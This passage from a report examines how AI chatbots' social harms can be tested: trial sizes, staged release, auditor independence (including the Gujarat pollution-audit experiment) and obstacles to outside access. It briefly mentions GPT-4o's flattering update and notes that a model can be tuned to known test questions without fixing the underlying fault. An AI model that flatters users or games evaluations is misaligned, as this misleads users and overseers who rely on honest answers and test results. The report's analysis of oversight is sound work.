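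(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If a chatbot trial with 3,000 participants finds no cases of a particular harm, it rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 1,000. This limit comes from the rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of participants when no cases are found. If 100 million people then use the chatbot, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 100,000 cases.

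| Participants, none harmed | Highest rate the trial leaves open | Cases at that rate among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true number of cases could be zero. But a company's announcement of "no serious harm among 3,000 participants" is weaker evidence of safety than most readers will think. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a trial of that size would have about a 74% chance of finding no cases, and 10,000 people would later be harmed among 100 million users.

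The table assumes that investigators would recognise a case caused by the product. But many serious harms also happen to people who don't use it, so one case in a trial proves little. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people would have a mental health crisis during the study period anyway, and that the chatbot raises this to 2 in 1,000. Using the formula from the housing trial, a study would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A smaller trial could easily miss this effect, which would cause 100,000 extra crises among 100 million users.

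Trials could detect rare harms more easily by studying the people most at risk. If the harm falls entirely on the 1% of users who are already severely depressed, an overall rate of 1 in 10,000 is a rate of 1 in 100 among them. A trial with 300 such people and no cases would rule out a rate much higher than that, whereas a trial with ordinary users would need 30,000 people to do the same for the overall rate. The researchers would have to provide clinical support and take particular care over consent. Many studies exclude vulnerable people for their own protection, and a good result from such a study is almost no evidence of how safe the product is for them.

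### Slow effects, effects at scale and new uses

Adding participants doesn't help a trial detect harm that takes longer to develop than the trial lasts. The four-week study of loneliness by OpenAI and MIT could not have detected dependence that develops after six months. Many company experiments are shorter still. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, testified in the New Mexico case that Meta commonly ran "very short-term experiments" and could instead measure long-term value to users.

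Slow harms are also less likely to cause an outcry. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because the change was sudden and easy to quote. A person who gradually comes to rely on a chatbot may have nothing to complain about and may even rate it higher.

While researchers wait for long-term evidence, a product can become so common that hardly any non-users are left for comparison. The New Mexico judge found that Meta's platforms had contributed substantially to a mental health crisis among the state's young people. One of the state's experts calculated from a 2023 survey that 1 in 10 children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts testified that research had not definitively established that social media causes such harm. The judge preferred the state's evidence, but the two sides were still arguing about causes more than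 a decade after Instagram became popular. A long randomised study in Instagram's early years could have made the answer much clearer.

Some effects appear only when a large share of a population uses a product. Suppose a chatbot writes such good job applications that people who use it get twice as many interviews as people who don't. A trial with a few hundred applicants would count this as a clear benefit. Once every applicant has the chatbot, employers still have the same number of interviews to offer, so the advantage disappears. Employers may also stop reading cover letters, which would hurt an applicant who writes unusually well. Adding a few thousand people to the trial would not reveal these effects, because they would still be competing mostly against people without the chatbot.

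A product can also harm people who don't use it. The judge compared Meta's platforms to a factory whose pollution spreads beyond its walls. Schools, hospitals and the police had to deal with the consequences of what happened to children online. Questioning only users would miss these effects, so a trial's designers might also need to ask teachers how much class time a product takes up.

Finally, people may begin to use a product for something that nobody tested. OpenAI said in 2025 that people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. A trial run then might have concentrated on homework and office work, and its results would have been accurate at the time. A company could track broad categories of use and decide in advance when to test again, for example if the share of conversations about personal problems doubles.

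### The argument for learning from public use

Because trials have these limits, OpenAI argues that it has to learn partly from releasing its products. It accepts that its tests "won't catch everything" and says real-world use helps it find subtle problems, such as changes in tone, and understand what matters most to users. OpenAI has long called its approach "iterative deployment", meaning it releases gradually more capable systems so that it and the public can adjust to each one before the next arrives.

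There are good reasons for this. No laboratory can reproduce the variety of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. Delay also keeps a helpful product from people who would benefit from it. And while a drug company can't remove a pill that someone has already swallowed, a company whose chatbot runs on its own computers can correct it within hours.

Other industries also rely on finding faults after release. Sullivan and Craig Deckard contrast medicine, which puts most of its effort into trials before sale, with cybersecurity, where outside researchers look for flaws in finished software and report them to its maker, sometimes for a reward. This works well when one skilled person can demonstrate the flaw, but less well for social harms. No single user can see that a medical chatbot is delaying treatment for speakers of one language, because the pattern shows up only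 when someone compares many users.

An objection to releasing a system in order to learn about its faults is that the public carries the risk while the company gets most of the information. Someone who acts on a chatbot's bad advice discovers the fault by being hurt, and withdrawing the product doesn't undo the harm. The company also gains revenue and a lead over its rivals by releasing early, so it has a reason to overestimate how much it can learn only by releasing.

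The four cases support this objection. Amazon found its tool's bias internally, and Meta's red team found the faults in the unreleased chatbot. Old hospital records were enough to show the weakness of Epic's model, and OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy with a script. The argument for public release is strongest for harms that are rare, slow or dependent on scale, but companies have also released products with faults that ordinary tests could have found.

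OpenAI expanded the GPT-4o update from a small A/B test to all ChatGPT users in about a day. If it had stopped at 1% of users for two weeks, far fewer people would have been exposed to the update. But to detect problems, OpenAI would also have needed to measure something other than whether users liked the model.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that works with technology companies, says in *Tech Industry Leaders Can Shape Responsible AI Beyond Model Deployment* that there is surprisingly little data on how AI systems behave once people are using them, and that most of what is known comes from occasional investigative reporting. It asks companies to monitor their models' effects and publish what they find. As an example, it gives Anthropic's Economic Index, which uses anonymised data on how people use Claude to study its effects on work.

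Even a staged release protects later users only if the company notices the harm to earlier ones. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 100 of its first 1 million users. Most of the harm will happen away from the chatbot, in homes and hospitals. If 5% of those affected report it, the company will receive five reports among thousands of complaints about slow replies and forgotten passwords.

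## Who should conduct the tests?

Amazon itself found the bias in its hiring tool, hospital researchers showed how weak Epic's sepsis model was, and ordinary users noticed that OpenAI's update flattered them. Each group had an advantage. Amazon's developers could look inside the program, the researchers had patients' records and no stake in Epic's sales, and the users talked to ChatGPT about far more subjects than OpenAI's testers had. Choosing a tester means weighing the tester's access to evidence against how much the tester could lose by reporting bad news.

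### Testers inside the company

The product team knows the system best. Its engineers can run a test, find the cause of a failure and fix it on the same day, without negotiating a contract. For ordinary faults, this is the quickest and cheapest approach. If the supplier of the housing chatbot had asked a Bengali-speaking colleague to read fifty translated answers, it might have caught the mistranslated "non-dependant" before the council's trial began.

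A developer's own team tests for the problems it has thought of, and it usually wants to launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns of groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away. It cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as an example of what can happen when a manufacturer certifies too much of its own work.

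A separate internal team has no design of its own to defend, and it can still see the training data and question the engineers. Its best-known weakness is that managers can overrule or dismiss its members. It may also ask the wrong questions. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, note that internal auditors work from the company's own principles and legal duties, which mostly reflect the concerns of customers and regulators. A company that sells software to the police will naturally look after the officers who use it, but residents of the areas they patrol may want something different. Raji also led the work on the 2020 internal audit procedure, and *Outsider Oversight* accepts that internal audits are valuable but argues against relying on them alone.

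Internal auditors can also come to focus on whatever is easiest to measure. Critics have accused Twitter, Facebook and the hiring software company HireVue of concentrating on fairness while neglecting privacy, misinformation and whether their products worked at all.

### Experts with the power to decide

As a partial remedy, the AI Now Institute recommended in 2017 that the industry hire experts from beyond computer science and engineering, such as social scientists and legal scholars, and "ensure they have decision making power" (Campolo and colleagues, ninth recommendation). It argued that engineers can't be expected to be experts in criminal justice, just as lawyers aren't expected to improve neural networks, so people who know a field should help lead decisions about systems built for it.

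The demand for power is harder for a company to accept. A company can hire a sociologist, ask for a memo and launch on the planned date regardless of the sociologist's findings. For the housing chatbot, real power might mean that an experienced benefits adviser helps choose the trial's questions and has to agree before the council moves to the next stage of the release. In the pneumonia example, a doctor in that position could have spotted the mistake about asthma.

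These experts have their own blind spots and interests. A benefits officer may dislike a chatbot that could replace colleagues, and a doctor may judge a medical chatbot against an ideal consultation that many patients can't get. An expert on the company's payroll also faces the same pressure as other employees. Following the recommendation should lead to better questions and better-informed decisions, but for these reasons it does little to make a company's results more believable to outsiders.

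### Assessors the company hires

An outside firm can bring skills that a company lacks and, under a confidentiality agreement, can examine material the company would never publish. If it works for several developers, it can also compare their methods and pass on good practice.

An outside auditor may not be independent, because the client chooses the firm, pays it and can hire another next time. HireVue commissioned an audit from a consultancy called ORCAA, which reviewed the documents for just one of HireVue's candidate assessments and did not independently test the company's data or models. HireVue controlled how the results were publicized and made people sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read the report. Another hiring software company, Pymetrics, helped frame the questions for its own "cooperative audit". Raji and colleagues conclude that an outside audit may be no different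 in practice from a company auditing itself if the company selects and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may examine and faces few consequences afterwards.

Studies of other industries suggest that this also happens outside hiring software. Drivers tend to abandon emissions testing stations that fail their cars, and stations with more services to sell are more likely to pass a car that should fail. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. Even without a bribe, an auditor who wants to keep a client can give it the benefit of the doubt.

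### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in western India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, who visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether a different arrangement would make the reports more honest.

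They worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system for two years. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), which was enough to do the work properly and make a modest profit.
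- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew about these "backchecks", but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, plants paid auditors about 24,000 rupees on average, which for most plants was less than the cost of taking and analysing all the samples. Some auditors were evidently inventing readings. The new rules made that risky. If each reading had a separate 20% chance of a backcheck, in which engineers repeated it, an auditor who invented ten readings would have had only about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of avoiding a backcheck on all of them.

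Under the old system, auditors often reported false readings. For particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in smoke, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while backchecks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

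The four changes cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Duflo and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the new scheme had attracted firms that were already more honest, because some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The regulator often imposed its harshest penalties, such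 as cutting off a plant's electricity, on plants far above the limit, but rarely on those slightly over it. Honest reports therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where they were likely to lead to harsh penalties.

The researchers made the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers doing the backchecks might have begun to collude with the auditors.

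### What carries over to AI

An AI developer that picks its own assessor has the same reason to prefer a lenient one as a factory does, so there is a good case for letting someone else choose and pay the assessor. Backchecks, in which a second team repeats the test, would also work well for scripted tests. A factory's smoke changes from day to day, but a developer can store a version of a chatbot so that the second team can ask it the same 300 questions a month later. The answers will vary a little, but an invented result should stand out.

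Other parts of the experiment fit AI less well. Gujarat's auditors measured quantities that had legal limits. Nobody has set a limit for emotional dependence on a chatbot, and two honest assessors may disagree about whether an answer is demeaning. A bonus for agreeing with a second team on such questions would give assessors a reason to guess the second team's answer instead of using their own judgement.

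Trials with people are also expensive to repeat. Repeating the housing study would require another 2,800 participants. It would be cheaper for a second team to reanalyse the raw data, re-mark a random sample of claims and phone some participants to confirm that they exist and did what the records describe.

Random assignment needs a large pool of auditors. The Gujarat experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year, all doing much the same work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at specialised organisations that evaluate the most advanced AI for safety. A purely random draw might assign a study of lonely teenagers to a group that specialises in biological weapons. An official body could instead draw from a shortlist of qualified assessors, and keep the chosen one for several years if the company takes a long time to understand. Duflo and colleagues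 suggest longer assignments for complicated businesses.

The most important difference is that Gujarat's regulator could close a plant after a bad report, while a developer whose chatbot fails a test for bias often faces no penalty. Better auditing might therefore give the public an accurate account of a problem that the company then does not fix.

### Independent researchers

Researchers whom the company neither hires nor pays can choose their own questions, so they sometimes find what others have overlooked. For years, NIST had the software and expertise to measure whether face recognition worked equally well for different groups, but it did not do so. It published its first such measurements in 2019, after Gender Shades, an independent audit of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. NIST's tests showed that Asian and African American people were up to 100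 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

Independent researchers, however, usually test a system only after its release, with no more access than any customer has. University careers depend on new findings, so scholars have little reason to repeat last year's bias test on this year's model. Yet repeat tests can be necessary. Facebook said it would stop its advertising system from discriminating in job and housing advertisements, and only repeated audits revealed that the problem had continued. Shocking results are also easier to publish than reassuring ones, so outside studies may make a product look worse than it is.

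For these reasons, Raji and colleagues object to laws that give special access only to academics. Journalists, law firms and public interest groups may care less than academics about novelty and more about whether a particular group is still suffering a particular harm.

### Government institutes

A government can examine secrets that a company would not show a university, and it doesn't depend on the company for its income. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, does this work. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release and do further research. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, similar partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, which began in 2024, were continuing under updated terms.

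By then, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that evaluators can see what a model could do if someone got past its protections. Few outside testers could match this access to models, or the centre's ability to involve experts from across the government and do some of the work in classified settings.

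The agreements are for national security testing, as the announcement's title indicates, and NIST mentions no tests for bias, privacy or emotional dependence. An evaluator looking for threats to the country would probably not be interested in a chatbot that gave worse medical advice in Spanish than in English. The narrow scope reflects NIST's priorities more than its ability, since it also ran the ARIA pilot with ordinary users. The agreements are also meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides what to do about a poor result.

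A government's priorities can change quickly. The centre began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it. Axios expected it to move from safety towards speeding up AI, but it kept testing models. By May, a new director had replaced a former Anthropic employee who was reportedly pushed out after four days.

Brundage and colleagues think governments will struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology. They want private auditors to do most of the work, with governments setting the rules and punishing negligent auditors. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, is a partial counterexample. It shows that a government can build a capable testing body if it is willing to pay for one.

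### The people affected

People affected by a system's decisions often know which mistakes matter. A claimant might add a false eviction warning to the council's list of serious errors, even if a family who received one was eventually paid the right amount.

One group of people affected by Facebook's advertising system, which decides who sees each advertisement, won a say in how outsiders would test it. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a trade union, several regional housing groups and individual consumers and job seekers were in a legal dispute with the company, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues report that the group had to demand access to study discrimination in the system as part of the settlement.

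No individual could have noticed the harm, since someone who never sees an advertisement for a flat doesn't know it existed. So the people affected raised the question, but they needed data and analysts to answer it. They also came to the problem only after the system was in use, and they needed a lawsuit to get that far.

Involving people earlier raises the problem of who speaks for them. In American cities, residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems with their streets, so a developer that relies on volunteers or complaints may hear least from those with the most to lose. A tenants' association may be dominated by people with secure tenancies and free evenings. The council could reduce this problem by paying participants, recruiting through food banks and advice centres as well as associations, and including people with different kinds of claim. It should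 involve them before it fixes the measures and the five-point limit, so that they can help make those choices rather than only comment on them. If it rejects their advice, it should publish its reasons.

### Two proposals for outside audits

Raji and colleagues compared 13 kinds of audit, in settings from sweet factories to nursing homes, to see what AI audits could learn from them. In every case, the auditor had some access to confidential information. Wherever a company chose and paid an outside auditor, the auditor needed accreditation from a recognised body.

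The paper's main proposal is an oversight board for AI auditors. It would be modelled on the board the United States created after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose accountants had approved misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from it. The AI board would set standards, vet auditors and discipline bad ones, and could ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. A regulator or accrediting body would choose the auditor, or a central fund would pay for the audit, an idea based partly on the Gujarat experiment. The paper also calls for a national system for reporting harm and a register of audit results, with at least a summary available to the public or to approved applicants.

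It advises auditors to ask narrow questions. A team could spend years on "Is there bias?", but an auditor can determine whether an advertising platform violates a particular part of the Fair Housing Act. The drawback is that many social harms, such as emotional dependence, break no law. Detailed rules can also encourage box-ticking. Most of the evidence comes from other industries, so it supports the general design better than any detail of how to audit AI.

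Brundage and colleagues (January 2026) focus on the companies that build the most advanced models. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a favourable result for one chatbot can mislead if the company also runs riskier versions that nobody checked. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
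|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Differences between the documents and actual practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of a model's inner workings, safety records and staff interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
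| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware and surprise inspections | Methods of cheating that no expert has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They count a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at the lowest level. The two highest levels were not yet feasible when they wrote. From the third level up, someone other than the company must fund the audits. For the lower levels, they list alternatives to company funding, including insurers, a regulator's fund and an industry levy, but do not choose between them.

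The levels help prevent vague claims, since "independently audited" could otherwise describe either three weeks of testing or three years inside the company. But they mainly measure how hard it would be for a company to hide something. An auditor could inspect every part of a model and still not know whether people who talk to it every night become lonelier.

The proposal covers some social harms, such as emotional dependence and encouragement of self-harm, but leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. It also doesn't cover organisations that only use someone else's model, so it wouldn't apply to the council with its housing chatbot or to an employer with a hiring tool. Several of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and could gain work if audits became standard. That doesn't make the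 proposal wrong, but it is a reason for someone else to decide how much auditing to require.

### Dividing the work

Some facts can come only from the developer, such as which data it used, how many versions it built, and which tests it ran and then dropped. On other matters, such as whether a chatbot is safe enough for teenagers, a developer's assurance is weak evidence even if its staff are honest. The public also needs an assessment from someone who would lose nothing by disagreeing with the developer.

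Suppose a company wants to release a medical chatbot. Its own engineers could run the scripted tests and the first red teaming, and record every result, including failures. Doctors and patients, including speakers of less common languages, would then help choose the outcomes and limits for a trial. An oversight board would assign an accredited assessor, paid from a central fund, to recruit the participants and analyse the results. The company would supply a fixed version of the chatbot and answer technical questions, but it wouldn't see the results until the analysis was finished. It could then correct factual errors in the report and have its objections recorded, but it couldn't change the conclusions.

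A government institute would test separately for weapons and hacking risks, and a regulator would supervise the assessors. After release, independent researchers could repeat the trial or investigate a question that everyone involved had missed.

No company could do all this for every update, especially if it releases a new version every ten weeks. Minor changes could go through internal tests alone, with an outside team repeating a random fifth of those tests. The company would need a full outside trial before offering the chatbot to a new group, such as children, or for a new purpose, such as advice on medication. The oversight board should decide which changes require a full trial, because a company in a hurry would be tempted to call a major change minor. The fund could charge developers according to their revenue, so that a start-up would pay less than Google.

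## Why is it hard to open the tests to outsiders?

Outsiders can test some AI systems without the developer's help, but they sometimes need access that only the developer can give, as NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), a US government publication, acknowledges. Companies have several main reasons to withhold that access: trade secrets, security, users' privacy, release deadlines, bad publicity and the risk that findings will become evidence in court. The strength of each reason depends partly on what the assessor wants to see.

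### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes several levels of access. With "black-box" access, an assessor can only send the system questions and read its answers. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. "White-box" access lets the assessor inspect the whole model, including the numbers it learned in training, and retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers resources beyond the model itself, such as training data, source code, internal test results and help from technical staff. An assessor can have this with or without access to the model's workings.

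The council's housing chatbot, which mistranslated "non-dependant" into Bengali, illustrates the differences.

| Access | What an assessor could do | What the assessor could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only (black-box) | Ask the same 300 questions in English and Bengali | The chatbot makes more mistakes in Bengali on these questions |
| Limited view inside (grey-box) | See how probable the model considered other translations | Whether it narrowly or strongly preferred the wrong word |
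| Whole model (white-box) | Examine which internal signals lead to the wrong word | What in the model may cause the mistake, and where else it might appear |
| Documents, data and staff (outside-the-box) | Read the supplier's test records and question its engineers | Whether the supplier knew, and which decision led to the mistake |

Nobody can ask a chatbot every possible question, so an assessor with black-box access can easily miss an unusual failure. The assessor also can't tell whether a safe answer came from the model itself or from a filter placed around it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. As far as was publicly known when Casper and colleagues wrote, voluntary outside audits of leading models had relied on questions and a few documents. Since then, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety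 ecosystem with external testing* (2025), some assessors have received models with fewer safeguards, as well as records of the models' reasoning.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides concrete evidence about the actual product, works on any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Google went further in 2021, telling European lawmakers that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than looking at its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because querying a model can prove that a fault exists, but finding the cause usually takes deeper access. An audit report should therefore state what access the assessor had, as Casper and colleagues recommend.

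Access to the model's internals often matters less for testing social impact. Bean's medical trial needed only chatbots that could answer questions and people to use them. An assessor repeating it before a release would need the unreleased product and permission to give it to volunteers. The assessor would also need usage records to find out which groups already rely on similar products. Those records fall under outside-the-box access, but none of the access levels covers what this kind of trial needs most, which is access to the users themselves.

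### Trade secrets

Developers spend heavily on methods that a rival could copy cheaply. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI worried that outside assessors working in their offices could take proprietary information to competitors. The worry is reasonable because few people specialise in evaluating advanced AI, so the same person could easily work at one developer this year and its rival the next.

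Developers find it harder to keep information secret when outside assessors need it as evidence. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an assessor needs to judge risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, if a chatbot flatters people because of the weight its training gives to users' ratings, an assessor would need to know that weight to identify the cause, but it is also a trade secret.

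Casper and colleagues suggest technical, physical and legal protections. A developer can let assessors run tests on a model's internals without being able to copy the model, provide a secure room for the work, and use the kinds of contracts that protect confidential information in audits in other industries. Anthropic, OpenAI and the assessors have also discussed having company employees watch the assessors and barring anyone from working inside two developers at once. But an engineer may be less frank with an assessor when a colleague is listening, and a ban on working at two companies at once would make it harder to find specialists, who are already scarce.

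When the two sides can't agree on a redaction, a neutral person with access to the full report could decide. For example, the company might have to disclose that its use of ratings increased flattery, but could keep secret exactly how much weight it gave them.

Most results on social impact reveal little that a competitor could use. A competitor can't learn how to build a chatbot from its error rate in Bengali, or from the share of volunteers who became dependent on it within two months. Protecting trade secrets is therefore a poor reason to withhold such results, though it is a good reason to keep a training method private.

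### Security

Assessors sometimes work with models whose safeguards the developer has removed, and thieves might find it easier to steal such a model from a small non-profit than from its developer. The simplest protection is to keep the model on the developer's computers. A published report can also be dangerous if it explains how to get past a safeguard. Software security researchers commonly give the maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. An AI assessor could similarly publish the safeguard's failure rate immediately and the method for getting past it later.

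In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Leading developers had for years trusted the institute as an assessor, but a senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute.

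The White House had some reason to ask OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers. A model that is good at finding flaws in software could endanger American networks until someone fixes those flaws. The request also followed a series of incidents, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). But the British institute normally tests models before release, and even a short delay can make that impossible. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that the companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days before news of the request. The two governments could have tested the models at the same time under agreed security rules.

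The administration had reversed its decision by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Developers can again give the institute early access, but they do so voluntarily, and the episode showed that the institute also depends on the US government's goodwill.

The White House has kept its testing rules secret too. President Trump's order of 2 June called for a framework, within 60 days, for reviewing advanced models. On 4 August, officials went through a draft with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish it, so only companies that might take part would know the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations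 objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Forlini could not establish whether the reason was national security or a wish to avoid criticism from outside experts.

It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train its model to pass them and attackers could learn from them. The case for secrecy is much weaker for the rules on which models qualify, who judges the results and what happens if they are bad. The government could publish those rules and keep the questions secret, much as an exam board publishes its syllabus but not the exam paper.

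### Users' privacy

Some of the best evidence of a chatbot's social effects is in its conversations with users. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and most have never agreed to let a researcher read what they wrote.

Past leaks show how easily sharing data with researchers can compromise users' privacy. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches for researchers to study, with numbers in place of users' names. Within days, reporters had identified one woman from her searches. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a university researcher's app collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users, and the data ended up with a political consultancy.

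A company can also use privacy as an excuse. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that shared the advertisements they saw with the researchers. Facebook said its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to act. An official at the commission replied that the settlement did not bar exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

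One remedy is for the assessor to write a program that the company runs on its own servers, and to receive only totals. Even totals can reveal something about one person. If a table shows that 12 users in a small town discussed eviction, and the number falls to 11 after a woman deletes her account, anyone who knows about the deletion can work out that she had discussed it. The company can prevent this by withholding small counts or adding a small random number to each total. The assessor would still need some way to check that the company ran the program on all the relevant records.

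A trial with volunteers largely avoids the problem, because participants can agree in advance to share their conversations. That is a reason to do more of the social impact testing before release, when the people involved know that they are in a study.

### Release deadlines

Outsiders usually need longer than employees because they have to negotiate a contract, get access and learn how the developer's tools work. One outside team that OpenAI admitted in late 2026 will stay for four months, and a company may release another model in that time. Even the 30 days in the White House scheme would be too short for a study like the one by OpenAI and MIT.

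A company has good reason to want a firm end date, since an assessor who could extend a review indefinitely could in effect block the release. But much of the work can be done before the model is finished. Suppose that recruitment and ethics approval take eight weeks, the study four and the analysis two. If the assessor completes recruitment and approval while developers are still training the model, the review delays the release by six weeks instead of 14. A standing panel of volunteers who have already agreed to be contacted about studies would make recruitment easier.

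OpenAI plans to let outside groups test its models during training, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Early access helps with scripted tests, but studies with volunteers need something close to the final product. If the company changed the chatbot's personality a week before launch, an assessor would have to repeat part of the study.

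### Bad publicity

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) write in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that a company can avoid damaging headlines and lawsuits by limiting outsiders' access, to the detriment of the public. They fear that AI developers will copy social media companies, which have used their terms of service to restrict critical research.

Companies have some reason to worry about unfair coverage. A newspaper may present a red team's failure rate as if it applied to ordinary conversations. A company that publishes its failures can also look worse than a rival that never ran the test. But if companies publish only their good results, readers can be badly misled even when every published result is true.

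In medicine, for example, a 2008 study by Erick Turner and colleagues checked how medical journals had reported 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the other 36, three were published as unfavourable, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and 22 were not published. A doctor who read every published article would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but by the FDA's assessment, 51% had.

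A 2007 American law requires the sponsors of many drug trials to enter them in a public register and report the results there. A register of AI trials could work the same way. The company would enter the question, the measures and a publication date before it knew the result, and readers would notice if nothing appeared on that date. The company could publish its reply next to the assessor's report to correct any misleading coverage. If all large developers had to register their trials and report the results, an honest company would no longer be the only one publishing bad results.

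### Findings as evidence in court

When a company investigates whether its product harms people, it creates documents that those people's lawyers may later obtain. The clearest example is Meta's research on its own platforms, which is detailed in a filing by American school districts that are suing Meta and other social media companies. Reuters described the filing in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025).

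In 2020, Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of what happened when people stopped using its platforms. According to internal documents quoted in the filing, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison of themselves with others. The filing says that Meta then called off further work and did not publish the findings. The explanation given inside the company was that negative press coverage of Meta had influenced the participants. But one researcher wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another employee worried that staying silent would resemble what the tobacco industry did over cigarettes.

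Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the allegations relied on cherry-picked quotations. The objection to the method has some merit, because people know whether they have given up Facebook, and those who expect to feel better may say they do. But if Meta was worried about this, it could have improved the study instead of ending it.

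A later experiment makes the result more plausible. Academics working with Meta paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 US election, and compared them with people who did so for only one week. The results, published in 2025, covered about 35,000 users. Emotional state improved by about 0.06 standard deviations among those who left Facebook for longer, and by about 0.04 among those who left Instagram for longer. The effects were small, and participants' expectations could have influenced them too, but they point in the same direction as Project Mercury.

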